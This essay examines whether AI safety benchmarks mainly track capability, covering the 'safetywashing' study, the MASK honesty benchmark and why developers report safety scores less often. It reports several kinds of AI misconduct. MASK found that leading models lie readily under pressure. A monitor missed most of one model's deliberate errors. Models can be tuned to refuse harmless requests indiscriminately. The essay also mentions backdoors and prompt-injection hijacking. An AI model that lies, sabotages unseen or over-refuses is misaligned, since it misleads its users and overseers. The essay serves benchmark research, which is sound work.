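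The argument for this advice draws on the "bitter lesson", computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that methods that use growing computing power tend to overtake those that depend on human ingenuity. If a safety property improves whenever models get larger, developers will probably deliver it anyway, so safety researchers can do more good by working on problems that persist or get worse. A high correlation can therefore be good news about a problem, provided that the benchmark really measures it. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, because random scores would also have a correlation near zero.

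In the conference version, Ren and colleagues also recommend that new safety methods aim to raise the capabilities correlation. This is compatible with their other recommendations because it applies at a later stage: researchers should first choose a problem that greater capability does not solve, then look for a training method that makes safety improve along with capability. The study has one example of such a change, on a test of whether models refuse to help with cyberattacks. In the longer version, the correlation on this test was −19.6% among base models and 40.4% among chat models, so more capable models tended to be safer after chat training.

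## How well do the study's conclusions hold up?

The central measurement in Ren and colleagues' study holds up fairly well, since later work on newer models also finds that several kinds of safety benchmark correlate with general capability. The study's wider conclusions are less secure. A high correlation is weak evidence about whether a safety method works, a benchmark can have a low correlation and still be bad, and the data don't settle the researchers' dispute with what they call alignment theory.

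### Comparing models and testing methods

The study compares different models, whereas much safety research changes one model and measures it before and after. Suppose a researcher trains a model to avoid common misconceptions, and its TruthfulQA score rises by ten points while its MMLU score stays the same. Judged by TruthfulQA, the method has worked, even though TruthfulQA scores have an 81.2% correlation with capability across models. The correlation would be a problem only if someone compared the model with a more capable one and credited the difference in scores to safety work.

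Ren and colleagues reply that researchers tend to stop holding the model fixed once a benchmark becomes popular. They acknowledge that people who work on detecting unfamiliar inputs commonly still hold it fixed. Their reply is a good reason to distrust TruthfulQA scores in a release announcement, where a developer compares different models, but it doesn't undermine a controlled experiment that uses the same questions.

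Capability accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in how models rank on TruthfulQA (the correlation of 0.812, squared, is 0.66), so models with similar capability can still differ. A tester could predict each model's score from its capability and consider only how far above or below the prediction the actual score falls. Desai and colleagues suggest a similar adjustment for future research. But the remaining third of the variation includes random error, so a small gap would mean little.

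### What slope adds to correlation

adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, summarised the study for readers of LessWrong, an online forum with many contributors who work on AI safety. A commenter called nostalgebraist asked why the study used slope as well as correlation to judge how open a benchmark is to safetywashing, since its methods section never defined slope. If slope means the slope of a regression line, the two are closely related:

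slope = correlation × (standard deviation of safety scores / standard deviation of capabilities scores)

For a given set of models, the last quantity is the same for every benchmark, so the only information slope adds is how widely the safety scores vary. Two benchmarks might both have a correlation of 0.8 with capability, while their scores have standard deviations of 15 points and 1 point. A model one standard deviation more capable would then score, on average, 12 points higher on the first benchmark and 0.8 points higher on the second. Only the first gain is large enough to be worth advertising. nostalgebraist suggested reporting the variation directly or using slope alone.

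adamk, a co-author of the study, replied that the team had not thought closely about the choice and agreed that variation was the more natural description. When models of very different capability get nearly the same score, adamk argued, a method aimed at safety should produce a gain that stands out. adamk added that this is usually true but not always. The exchange changes how the researchers should present the result and leaves the correlations themselves untouched.

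### Negative correlations

WMDP's correlation with capability is negative only because Ren and colleagues reversed its scores. Across all three subjects, the correlation for chat models was −88.6%. Without the reversal it would have been +88.6%, higher than MMLU's 83.2%, so WMDP tracks capability about as closely as any benchmark in the study.

The reversal is still reasonable, and Ren and colleagues call the negative correlation obvious. But that correlation should not count as evidence that WMDP measures something separate from capability.

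Inability can look like safety in tests of behaviour too. AgentHarm gives an AI agent harmful tasks and measures how much of each task it completes. Wang and colleagues subtracted this result from one to get a safety score, so a model that tries and fails can score as well as one that refuses. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the highest score of the 18 models they compared, but was among the weakest on GPQA. It was also the worst at recognising harmless behaviour on R-Judge, which asks models to judge records of agents' actions. It correctly identified only 4% of the harmless records.

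### Low correlations

Ren and colleagues grant that a low correlation is no proof of quality. How far random error lowers a correlation depends on the benchmark's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that would reappear in a repeat of the test. For a capabilities score with little error of its own:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √reliability

A safety benchmark with a true correlation with capabilities of 80% and a reliability of 0.2 would have a measured correlation of about 36%. Noise would therefore put it below the study's 40% threshold and make it look safe from safetywashing.

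Some of the study's bias results fit this explanation. On CrowS-Pairs, the correlation was −31.6% for base models and 28.5% for chat models. On BBQ's ambiguous questions, it was 30.8% for base models and −37.3% for chat models. Chat training might have reversed both relationships, but with 26 or 27 models, chance can also produce correlations of this size. Eight of the chat models are also different sizes of one model, Qwen-1.5, so the group is less varied than its size suggests.

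Wang and colleagues show how unstable such figures can be. Across 18 models, they found almost no correlation (0.02) between skill at clearing harmless records on R-Judge and safety on AgentHarm. In their first seven models, the correlation had been −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

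A benchmark can also have a low correlation with capability because its score rewards the wrong thing, and the correlation won't reveal this. On R-Judge, the share of harmless records that a model clears barely tracks its MMLU score, so it looks like the kind of measure Ren and colleagues recommend. Yet a model that called every record harmless would get a perfect score. R-Judge's official score, F1, has the opposite weakness, which a correlation with capability wouldn't reveal either. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 2π/(1 + π). For R-Judge, π is 0.527, so this model would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 real models that Wang and colleagues tested.

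### Would newer models give the same results?

Another commenter on the forum post, shash42, objected that the correlations describe the history of AI progress more than they describe the benchmarks. More capable models usually come out later, when developers know more about safety training, so capability and safety scores could rise together without one causing the other. If developers began to remove hazardous knowledge from their best models, WMDP's correlation would turn positive. Someone could also lower a correlation on purpose by choosing models with more safety training.

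adamk agreed that the correlations depend on the choice of models and capability benchmarks, and defended them as a practical starting point for predicting which safety problems will persist as models grow. adamk thought the method made most sense for models built with similar techniques, or even from a single family.

The study's results for base models partly answer shash42's objection. These models have had little or no safety training, so better safety training cannot explain why the more capable ones score higher. The correlation between their capability and their score was still 69.7% on TruthfulQA, 70.3% on ETHICS and 80.4% on GPQA. Greater knowledge and better reasoning are the likelier cause on these three tests. The objection is stronger for jailbreak tests, because developers train models directly for the behaviour those tests measure.

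adamk and colleagues expected some results to change in newer models. In a footnote to the forum post, they note that TruthfulQA scores tracked scale less closely in weaker models. Larger models were generally less truthful on that test in 2021, but by 2024 more capable models did better. They thought sycophancy would probably follow the same course. If it does, the −66.8% correlation that made sycophancy look like a lasting problem will apply to only one generation of models.

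This weakens the advice to concentrate on problems that capability doesn't solve. A researcher in 2021 could have chosen TruthfulQA for that reason and seen the problem shrink within three years. Following the advice requires forecasting which problems capability won't solve, and the correlation is only one piece of evidence for that forecast.

### The attack on alignment theory

Besides criticising benchmarks, Ren and colleagues conclude that alignment theory is "a counterproductive paradigm for guiding ML safety research" and that measurement should replace it. By alignment theory they mean chains of abstract argument from a large-scale risk to a claim about how AI systems will behave. The forum post exempts broader speculation from this criticism, and credits early conceptual work with the useful idea of corrigibility, roughly an AI system's willingness to let people correct it.

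For most areas of safety, the study presents verbal arguments on both sides before the correlations. On adversarial attacks, the correlations differed by type of attack, so neither the argument that intelligence would solve the problem nor the opposing argument from optical illusions was right for every type. Ren and colleagues take this as proof that nobody could have settled the question by argument.

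The example shows that confident claims about current models need testing, but the arguments still had some value, since the one about optical illusions was right about jailbreaks. The study also didn't measure how well theorists predict. To do that, it would have had to ask people to forecast the correlations before seeing them, then compare their forecasts with a simple rule or with chance.

A larger difficulty is that the benchmarks the study tests may not capture the properties that alignment theory is about. One of the main concerns in alignment theory is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. MT-Bench, one of the study's two tests of alignment, only rates answers in conversations, so a system with a badly chosen goal could do very well on it. Its 78.7% correlation with capability therefore shows that the test would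 not detect goal misgeneralisation, but leaves open whether the problem exists.

Ren and colleagues partly concede this. They write that if dangerous exceptions do persist in more capable models, current alignment benchmarks fail to capture them. Similarly, according to a footnote in the forum post, a benchmark with a high correlation may have missed the property it was meant to measure. These concessions support a narrower conclusion than the paper's: developers should not use these tests as evidence that they have addressed the theorists' concerns.

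### An independent test of 56 benchmarks

Desai and colleagues borrowed two ideas from the social sciences to check whether benchmarks measure what their makers intend. Convergent validity means that tests of the same thing should agree, so two anxiety questionnaires should rank people in a similar order. Discriminant validity means that tests of different things should agree less, so an anxiety questionnaire and a vocabulary test should rank people differently.

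Psychologists usually check a new test against one that others have already validated. AI researchers have few if any validated benchmarks, so Desai and colleagues compared groups of benchmarks with each other. They sorted their 17 capability benchmarks into four concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, and their 39 safety benchmarks into seven, such as bias and refusal. They ran all 56 on 53 models, then dropped four that barely separated the models and four whose scores depended too much on answer format. They calculated the rank correlation across models for every pair of the remaining 48.

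The capability benchmarks gave consistent results, but the reasoning and knowledge tests may not measure separate abilities, because reasoning tests correlated with knowledge tests about as strongly as with one another. Safety benchmarks often gave conflicting results, even when they were meant to measure the same concept. For bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe text, many of the correlations were near or below zero.

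Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with tests of other safety concepts. This supports Ren and colleagues' main finding, but the difference was only 0.04 on average. The comparison also leaves out whether each correlation was positive or negative. More capable models did worse on tests of privacy and unsafe behaviour, which include WMDP.

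Desai and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for models released before October 2024 and for models released from that month on, a period the 2024 study could not cover.

| Result | All 53 models | Before October 2024 | October 2024 onward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation within capability concepts minus that within safety concepts | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Extra correlation of the four safety concepts with capability | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
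| Correlation between refusal and over-refusal scores | −0.42 | −0.51 | −0.30 |
| BBQ accuracy: average correlation with reasoning tests minus that with bias tests | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

#### One ability or two

Two benchmarks can rank models alike even if models succeed on them for different reasons, so Desai and colleagues also looked at individual questions. They used a standard model from educational testing:

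probability that model m answers question i correctly = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_m − b_i))

Here θ_m is the ability of model m and b_i is the difficulty of question i. For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers fitted this formula twice, first with a single ability per model and then with a separate ability for each benchmark. They hid a fifth of the answers and checked which version predicted them better. If two abilities predict no better than one, the benchmarks probably measure much the same thing.

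The accuracy measure was AUC, the chance that a correct answer gets a higher predicted probability than an incorrect one. Using two abilities raised AUC by an average of 0.012 for pairs of capability benchmarks and 0.032 for pairs that shared a safety concept. The gain was also 0.012 for pairs of one ethics and one capability benchmark. By this test, ethics benchmarks belong with the capability benchmarks, as ETHICS did in the 2024 study.

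#### Refusal and over-refusal

Refusal tests measure how often a model declines harmful requests, and over-refusal tests measure how often it answers harmless ones that look suspicious, such as how to "kill" a computer program. Models that did well on one kind of test tended to do badly on the other. A developer can therefore raise a model's refusal score by making it more cautious about everything, or its over-refusal score by making it less cautious, so neither score alone shows whether the model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

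The 2024 study's method has a gap. Ren and colleagues judged jailbreak tests hard to use for safetywashing because their scores had low or negative correlations with capability. But a developer could still raise those scores in a different misleading way, by making its model refuse requests indiscriminately.

#### BBQ and the effect of format

Desai and colleagues also checked whether particular benchmarks were mislabeled. They took BBQ accuracy's average correlation with reasoning tests, ignoring signs, and subtracted its average correlation with other bias tests. The difference was 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23), so BBQ accuracy is closer to a reasoning test than to a bias test.

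That conclusion applies to the combined score. Desai and colleagues averaged scores on BBQ's ambiguous and disambiguated questions, but in the 2024 study only the disambiguated scores correlated with capability. Much of the result may therefore come from the reading exercise built into BBQ, and the ambiguous questions alone could still be a reasonable test of bias.

For comparison, the researchers ran the same check on OR-Bench, an over-refusal test. It was closer to other over-refusal tests than to any capability concept they tried, so the method doesn't label everything as capability.

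A shared format was also a better predictor of how closely two benchmarks correlated than a shared concept was, and the tests that used a language model as judge tended to form their own group. Race and gender bias scores from the same benchmark were far more alike than gender bias scores from two different benchmarks.

Format may therefore explain some of the pattern in the 2024 study. ETHICS, GPQA and the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA have fixed answers, like most of the benchmarks behind the capabilities score. The jailbreak tests, whose results did not correlate with that score, use free-form responses and a classifier. But format can't explain the whole pattern, because MT-Bench uses free-form answers and a language-model judge and still correlates highly with the capabilities score, while the sycophancy test has fixed options and a strongly negative correlation.

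#### Limits of the test

Desai and colleagues do not treat weak agreement between safety benchmarks as proof that the benchmarks are badly built. The Apgar score for newborns, for example, adds up five signs that need not rise and fall together. "Bias" may similarly cover several distinct problems, in which case good tests of it would disagree. The researchers also had to decide for themselves which concept each benchmark measured, often from vague descriptions, and they left out every test that takes more than one turn. Their results show which benchmarks need a closer look, but not why each one gives the results it does.

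### MASK and the separation of honesty from accuracy

Ren and colleagues recommended building benchmarks that exclude capability by design. Several of them tried to build one for honesty in a project by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which Hendrycks co-authored, describes the project.

MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) first measures what a model believes in neutral circumstances, then puts the model under pressure to say something else. MASK counts the model as dishonest if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief. It scores accuracy separately, by whether the belief is true.

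Suppose one model believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, another believes it is Sydney, and both say Sydney when pressured to. Both answers would be wrong on an ordinary factual test. By MASK's definition, the first model lied, while the second was honest but mistaken. Teaching the second model more geography would make it more accurate but not more honest.

MASK has over 1,500 examples written or checked by people. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), a paper on one technique for making models more honest, lists its six categories:

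| Category | What the model faces |
|---|---|
| Known facts | A situation that encourages it to misstate a widely documented fact |
| Situation-provided facts | Private information, with encouragement to tell the user something false |
| Doubling down | A falsehood it has already told, which it can repeat or correct |
| Fabricated statistics | A temptation to invent or alter figures |
| Continuations | A draft containing falsehoods, with a request to continue it |
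| Disinformation | A request to produce misinformation |

In the second category, the test does not need to ask for the model's belief, because the prompt has already supplied the facts.

Larger models had more accurate beliefs on MASK but were not more honest. Many leading models that scored well on truthfulness benchmarks still lied readily under pressure. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues also found that representation engineering, which steers a model's internal activations, could improve honesty. MASK therefore fits the 2024 study's recommendation, because it measures a problem that larger models did not solve but that a safety method could reduce somewhat.

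MASK also complicates the study's attack on alignment theory. The distinction between truthfulness and honesty comes from conceptual work on AI, and the 2024 study listed it among its "dubious intuitive arguments". A year later, a team that included some of the same researchers used that distinction to decide what MASK should measure, and the results showed that the difference was real.

MASK's design does not entirely remove the effect of capability on scores. Some of the pressure it puts on models comes through instructions, which more capable models are generally better at following. In the 2024 study, scores on IFEval, a test of simple instructions such as word limits, had a 57.8% correlation with capability. A larger model might therefore lie more often because it follows instructions better. Some answers may also be obvious role-play, which xAI's revised version of MASK does not count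 as lying.

At least two leading developers, xAI and Anthropic, have adopted MASK, which is more than have adopted most of this group's safety benchmarks. This shows that a test can separate safety from capability and still attract developers.

### Measuring risk as well as behaviour

A benchmark can be independent of capability and still be a poor measure of harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and compares them with how engineers assess risk in fields such as aviation and medicine. It makes ten recommendations on which risks a benchmark includes, how it quantifies them, and how its score relates to events outside the test.

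Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 test only for known problems with prepared prompts. Another 33 search for new forms of a known problem, for example by having a program rewrite prompts until one succeeds. Only two look for failures that nobody anticipated. Yu and colleagues recommend more open-ended searches, including tests in which several AI systems interact. They also want every benchmark to state what it leaves out, which only 72 do.

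The second group of recommendations concerns probability and severity. About 79% of the benchmarks mainly report the share of responses that pass or fail, so a rude remark can count as much as usable instructions for a weapon. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. Yu and colleagues recommend established severity scales, like those doctors use for injuries and security specialists use for software flaws.

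Yu and colleagues also propose combining a failure rate with an estimate of how often the situation arises in real use. For example, suppose two AI systems each comply with 5% of harmful requests in a test, so their benchmark scores are the same. If one request in 10,000 is harmful on the first system and one in 1,000 on the second, the first will comply with about 5 harmful requests per million requests and the second with about 50. Multiplying the number of failures by the expected cost of each gives an estimate of total harm. In their illustration, they put the annual liability of a medium-sized platform at roughly $10,000.

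The remaining recommendations are that benchmark makers define what they are measuring and check that their scores track it in practice. For example, a model that produces half as much toxic text in a test does not necessarily cause half as much harm.

These proposals would make one form of safetywashing harder. A more capable model may fail less often but do more damage when it does, and a pass rate would show only the drop in failures. The proposals would also make safety benchmarks more expensive and less uniform, because the same model can carry different risks in a homework app and a biology laboratory. Estimating those risks requires data on real use, which outside researchers seldom have.

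## Why are capability scores reported more readily than safety scores?

The many faults of safety benchmarks can't alone explain why developers report them less, because developers kept citing Humanity's Last Exam, a capability benchmark, after FutureHouse disputed many of its answers. There are at least seven other possible reasons. Capability scores make good advertising, and capability tests are easy to grade. Safety scores can embarrass a developer, duplicate its internal tests or become outdated. Safety methods take engineering time and sometimes reduce performance, and the sites that rank models mostly measure capability. These reasons could all be true together, so the most informative cases are those where they predict different outcomes.

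Much of the direct evidence on motives comes from two sets of interviews. *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews in September 2024 with 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks, or decided against using them, in research, product development or policy. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews a year later with ten people from for-profit and non-profit model developers. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." Both samples are small and the interviewees were anonymous, so the interviews are better evidence of which motives exist than of how common they are.

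### Advertising

Training a more capable model raises a developer's capability scores without extra work, and the developer can put those scores in its release announcement. If developers reported scores only to advertise, they would report the safety benchmarks that rise with capability and leave out the rest. GPQA and BBQ both fit this pattern well. Google DeepMind presented scores on BBQ's easier questions, which are reading exercises, as a safety result.

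Developers also vary how they describe a benchmark to suit the product. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, but Baack and colleagues found that only 53.7% of the 2025 announcements presented it as a coding test. DeepSeek and Mistral sometimes called it a test of reasoning, and xAI switched its label from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks in announcements mainly to position their models in the market.

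Capability scores aren't always free. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critiques of benchmarking for the European Commission's research service, cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on a single test, ARC-AGI. Whether a score impresses people seems to matter more than whether it is free.

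It is less clear whom the scores persuade. A venture capitalist told Hardy and colleagues that public benchmarking "has become like propaganda" and didn't help in picking young companies. People who build products mostly used scores to rule models out, and could end a project over a bad result, but they didn't deploy a model just because it scored well. Developers still have a reason to publish the standard scores, because customers may never run their own trials of a model that lacks them.

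The advertising explanation does not fit ETHICS well. Scores on it correlate with general capability about as strongly as MMLU scores do, so a developer could have advertised steady moral progress with almost no effort, but none of the leading developers seems to have done so.

### Agreed answers and cheap grading

An exam question has one accepted answer, which a program can usually check. Developers disagree more about what counts as a safe or fair answer. Stanford HAI points out that a fairness measure that works for a hiring tool may not work for medical diagnosis. One of the people Reuel and colleagues interviewed similarly called bias "very contextual".

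Another difference is that a developer can advertise a model by showing that it is better at mathematics than its rivals, but a model that is safer than its rivals may still be unsafe. A policy researcher told Hardy and colleagues that benchmarks are good for comparing models, but that measuring a model's absolute risk is much harder because people will use it in ways the test doesn't cover.

Another interviewee, who built safety tests at a company, said the team rarely reported a single number because improving one score often lowered another. For example, a model trained to refuse more harmful requests may also refuse more harmless ones. The lack of a single number annoyed the developers, who wanted one to optimise.

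If grading were the main obstacle, developers would report safety benchmarks with fixed answers and avoid those with free-form answers. The next table compares this prediction and that of the advertising explanation with seven benchmarks that safety researchers built.

| Benchmark | Does a more capable model look better on it? | Fixed answers? | Reported by leading developers in 2025 or 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
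| GPQA | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a capability benchmark |
| BBQ (accuracy) | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| ETHICS | Yes | Yes | None found |
| TruthfulQA (multiple-choice) | Yes | Yes | None found, though some did in 2023 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | No, it looks more dangerous | Yes | Yes |
| MASK | No | No | Yes |
| HarmBench | No | No | None found |

The advertising explanation correctly predicts whether developers report three of the seven benchmarks (GPQA, BBQ and HarmBench). The easy-grading explanation correctly predicts those three and the Virology Capabilities Test. Neither explains why developers report MASK but not ETHICS. ETHICS relies on ordinary American moral standards, so people may not agree on its answers, but developers report MMLU without objecting to the moral questions it takes from ETHICS.

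The difficulty of grading better explains why developers underreport bias scores than why they underreport refusal scores. Stanford HAI notes that tests of refusal and jailbreak resistance apply similarly to most models, yet developers still vary widely in whether and how they report them. Developers also use capability tests with free-form answers. Another language model has to grade answers to Humanity's Last Exam, and many of the newest capability tests involve long tasks with no single right answer.

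### Bad publicity and legal risk

A developer that publishes a poor safety score gives journalists a headline and might give a plaintiff evidence. Reuel and colleagues provide the best data on what developers report. They read what developers published with the release of 186 models and scored how much detail it gave on each of seven social effects. An effect scored 0 if the developer didn't mention it, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results and 3 for results with enough detail to interpret them.

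The next table averages their quarterly figures into years, weighted by the number of models. "Sensitive content" covers things like hate speech and violence.

| Year | Models | Sensitive content | Bias | Environmental costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 1.12 | 0.94 | 1.71 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| 2025 (to September) | 47 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.23 |

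Environmental impact is a useful comparison, although it isn't a safety benchmark. Developers already knew how to report energy use and emissions in 2022, so difficulty of measurement can't explain why reporting has fallen since. One interviewee said the subject had become "touchy" and that companies worried about looking bad "just don't report anything." Another said that the company downplayed bias because of the political climate. Part of the decline could come from a changing mix of developers, but Reuel and colleagues also found that individual companies reported less over time. Meta, for instance, reported bias in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its latest release.

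Fear of bad publicity can also lead companies to test more, whether or not they publish the results. An interviewee said that businesses concentrate on toxic output because they already manage it as a corporate risk, while bias is less closely tied to their reputation. In the table, reporting on sensitive content has held up better than reporting on bias.

Some developers publish embarrassing results. xAI published results on Grok 4.1's dishonesty, and OpenAI reported that its monitor failed to catch most of GPT-6 Astra's deliberate errors. Both appeared in system cards, which have fewer and more specialised readers than release announcements. Fear of bad publicity may therefore discourage developers from putting safety scores in announcements more than it discourages them from publishing the scores at all.

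The interviewees said less about lawsuits than about reputation. Reuel and colleagues still recommend "safe harbor" rules, which would protect developers from legal consequences when they report problems in good faith.

### Tests that fit a company's own policies

Developers that publish no safety scores may still test safety internally, as Stanford HAI notes. The interviewee who built safety tests preferred internal ones, telling Hardy and colleagues that public benchmarks didn't fit the company's own definition of safety because "policy is specific to our company."

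If this explanation is right, safety reporting should differ from company to company, and it does. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that the safety language in open-weight models' documentation depends more on who developed the model than on its popularity or technical features. Companies might also produce this pattern by copying their own earlier documents. Still, the result counts against explanations based only on the benchmarks, since every developer has access to the same ones.

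But internal tests of capabilities are just as common. Product developers told Hardy and colleagues that they built their own because public ones didn't match their customers' tasks. One called MMLU's questions "awful" and many of them irrelevant, yet developers still publish MMLU scores. A company's own policy can explain why it doesn't need HarmBench to make decisions, but not why it doesn't also run HarmBench and publish the score. Hardy and colleagues found that the likely reason is custom. A researcher said that people use MMLU and similar tests "because everyone uses them". A score is only useful for comparison if competitors publish theirs, and no safety benchmark is reported that widely yet.

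### Public test sets that wear out

Once a set of harmful requests is public, a developer can train its model to refuse those particular requests. The model may then get a perfect score and still comply with a slightly different request. This is a good reason to use private or constantly changing tests, as OpenAI does.

Capability benchmarks have the same problem, though, and developers have been slow to drop them. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google. Four of the five had used MATH, although earlier research had found signs that many leading models had memorised some of its test questions. In August 2026, xAI was also still reporting StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests from 2024.

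Capability tests are easier to replace than safety tests. The AIME, a math competition for American schools, provides new problems every year, but no similar event regularly produces new harmful requests for safety tests. This may help explain why safety benchmarks fall out of use, but many were never widely reported.

### The cost of safety methods

Running a benchmark does not change the model, whereas adopting a method such as RMU or circuit breakers means changing it, checking for side effects and perhaps accepting worse performance. Stanford HAI cites recent studies in which training that improved one property, such as safety or privacy, consistently made others worse. RMU, for example, removed some harmless knowledge along with hazardous knowledge.

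This would explain why there is more evidence that developers use this group's tests than its methods. It would also explain why Anthropic and OpenAI rely on classifiers outside the model, which they can adjust without retraining it. Yet developers do accept some loss of performance for safety. Claude Fable 5's safeguards, for instance, lowered its score on Humanity's Last Exam. Anthropic evidently accepted this, but it chose a different method from the group's.

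Prandi and colleagues found that all five developers had used MMLU but only two had used BBQ. Both are multiple-choice tests that are cheap to run, so cost can't explain why developers report one and not the other.

### Independent ranking sites

Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI and Arena mostly measure capability, so a better safety score does little to raise a developer's standing on these sites. If the sites influence which scores developers report, a well-known safety ranking should change which scores they report.

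Safety rankings exist, such as AILuminate from the industry consortium MLCommons, which grades how models respond to hazardous requests. Several leading models have earned its "Very Good" or "Good" grades, according to Stanford HAI. But AILuminate is not among the 15 benchmarks that Baack and colleagues found most popular in the 2025 release announcements, so developers did not widely advertise their grades there.

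One reason may be that the safety grades are too coarse to advertise. A developer can't claim to have beaten its rivals if several of them share its grade. MLCommons has also tested models against jailbreaks, and every model did worse than it did under normal use. A developer that advertised its ordinary grade would invite questions about its jailbreak result.

It is hard to tell whether ranking sites lead developers to concentrate on capability or just measure what developers and customers already care about.

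### Tests that developers need for their own decisions

Tests of hazardous knowledge don't fit the advertising explanation. A high score on the Virology Capabilities Test suggests that a model could help someone work with dangerous viruses, which is a poor selling point. Anthropic and OpenAI publish their scores anyway, because both use the test to decide which safeguards a model needs. That decision requires a threshold, and the scores of expert virologists are an obvious one.

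No developer has promised to do something at a particular score on ETHICS or HarmBench, so a developer learns little from either that would change its plans. Developers do have a use for prompt injection results, which helps explain why they report them. Business customers who let an AI agent read their email need to know whether a stranger can hijack it, so a good result helps sell the product.

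Developers thus seem to adopt a safety benchmark when it helps them sell a model or decide what to do with it. The interviewee told Reuel and colleagues something similar about product adoption, business metrics and regulation. It is less clear whether MASK fits this pattern. Honesty may matter to customers, but there is no direct evidence that this is why xAI and Anthropic adopted it.

### The SafeBench prizes

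In March 2024, the Center for AI Safety opened a competition called SafeBench to increase the supply of useful safety benchmarks. Its newsletter *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, which announced the winners, reports nearly 100 entries. Judges considered how clearly each benchmark assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easy it was to score. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, funded three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000.

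In its system card for Grok 4.1, xAI has since reported results on two of the three top winners, Cybench (hacking) and AgentDojo (prompt injection). The third, BackdoorLLM, tests for hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted in a model. It doesn't appear in the developers' documents discussed above.

The SafeBench prizes probably don't explain why developers used Cybench and AgentDojo. Anthropic and the American and British AI safety institutes were already using Cybench when the Center for AI Safety announced the winners. Developers also had other reasons to use the two benchmarks, since Cybench measures a dangerous capability and AgentDojo measures a problem that worries customers. The prize money went to the researchers who built the tests, so developers weren't paid to report results.

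### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which has a chapter on safety and security for models that could cause severe, large-scale harm. The code's measures on evaluation and reporting don't name any specific benchmarks. They list benchmarks only as one possible method, alongside red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and studies of how much a model helps its users.

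The code still favours some kinds of test. Developers that sign it must normally define measurable levels of risk by what a model can do. They may also consider how the model tends to behave, but don't have to. They must report how the model's scores compare with human scores, where those exist. The Virology Capabilities Test suits these requirements well, more so than a test of bias or honesty.

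Developers send the results to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. They must include all results relevant to the risks and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. But they publish only high-level summaries, and only when needed, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Regulators could therefore learn much about a model's safety while customers and outside researchers learn little more than before.

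A developer also could not satisfy the code just by running familiar public benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU, BBQ, TruthfulQA and Humanity's Last Exam, by the abilities and tendencies that the code lists. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to make things up. None concerned a model evading human oversight, copying itself or doing AI research on its own. This is partly because all six are question-and-answer tests, which are a poor way to study such behaviour. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also quotes a safety policy in which a company says that few public benchmarks directly target the most serious risks, and names AILuminate as one of the exceptions.

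The Commission's Joint Research Centre has proposed that regulators use safety benchmarks, together with measures of capability, to identify models that pose large-scale risks. This would give safety benchmarks a larger legal role. But the centre says that safety benchmarks for these risks are still in development, so regulators might have few good ones to choose from.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, doesn't name a benchmark either. Before releasing such a model, a developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), contrasts this with the EU's rules, under which developers report directly to regulators.

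Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. It must explain how they take account of national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices, according to a digest of the bill on CalMatters. If one of those standards included a particular benchmark, developers would face some pressure to use it or explain why they don't. For now, a developer can comply by summarising its own private tests.

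The law took effect in January 2026, and there is little sign so far that it has changed which benchmarks developers report. In early 2026, Google DeepMind and OpenAI still reported none of the safety benchmarks that Desai and colleagues looked for, and the bias tests that Anthropic reported don't concern the catastrophic risks the law covers. xAI was already publishing scores on tests of dangerous abilities before the law took effect.

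Developers now publish long system cards with many results on biological and cyber risks, as the law would encourage. But several did so before the law existed, so it may have made an existing practice compulsory without spreading it much. The EU's rules have had even less time to work, since the Commission could only begin enforcing them in August 2026.

### How well the evidence supports each explanation

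The advertising explanation is best supported for release announcements, where developers choose benchmarks freely and report almost no safety scores. It explains system cards less well. The best predictor of whether a test appears in a system card is whether it helps the developer make a decision or answer a customer's question, which is why dangerous-capability tests are reported more often than tests of ethics or bias.

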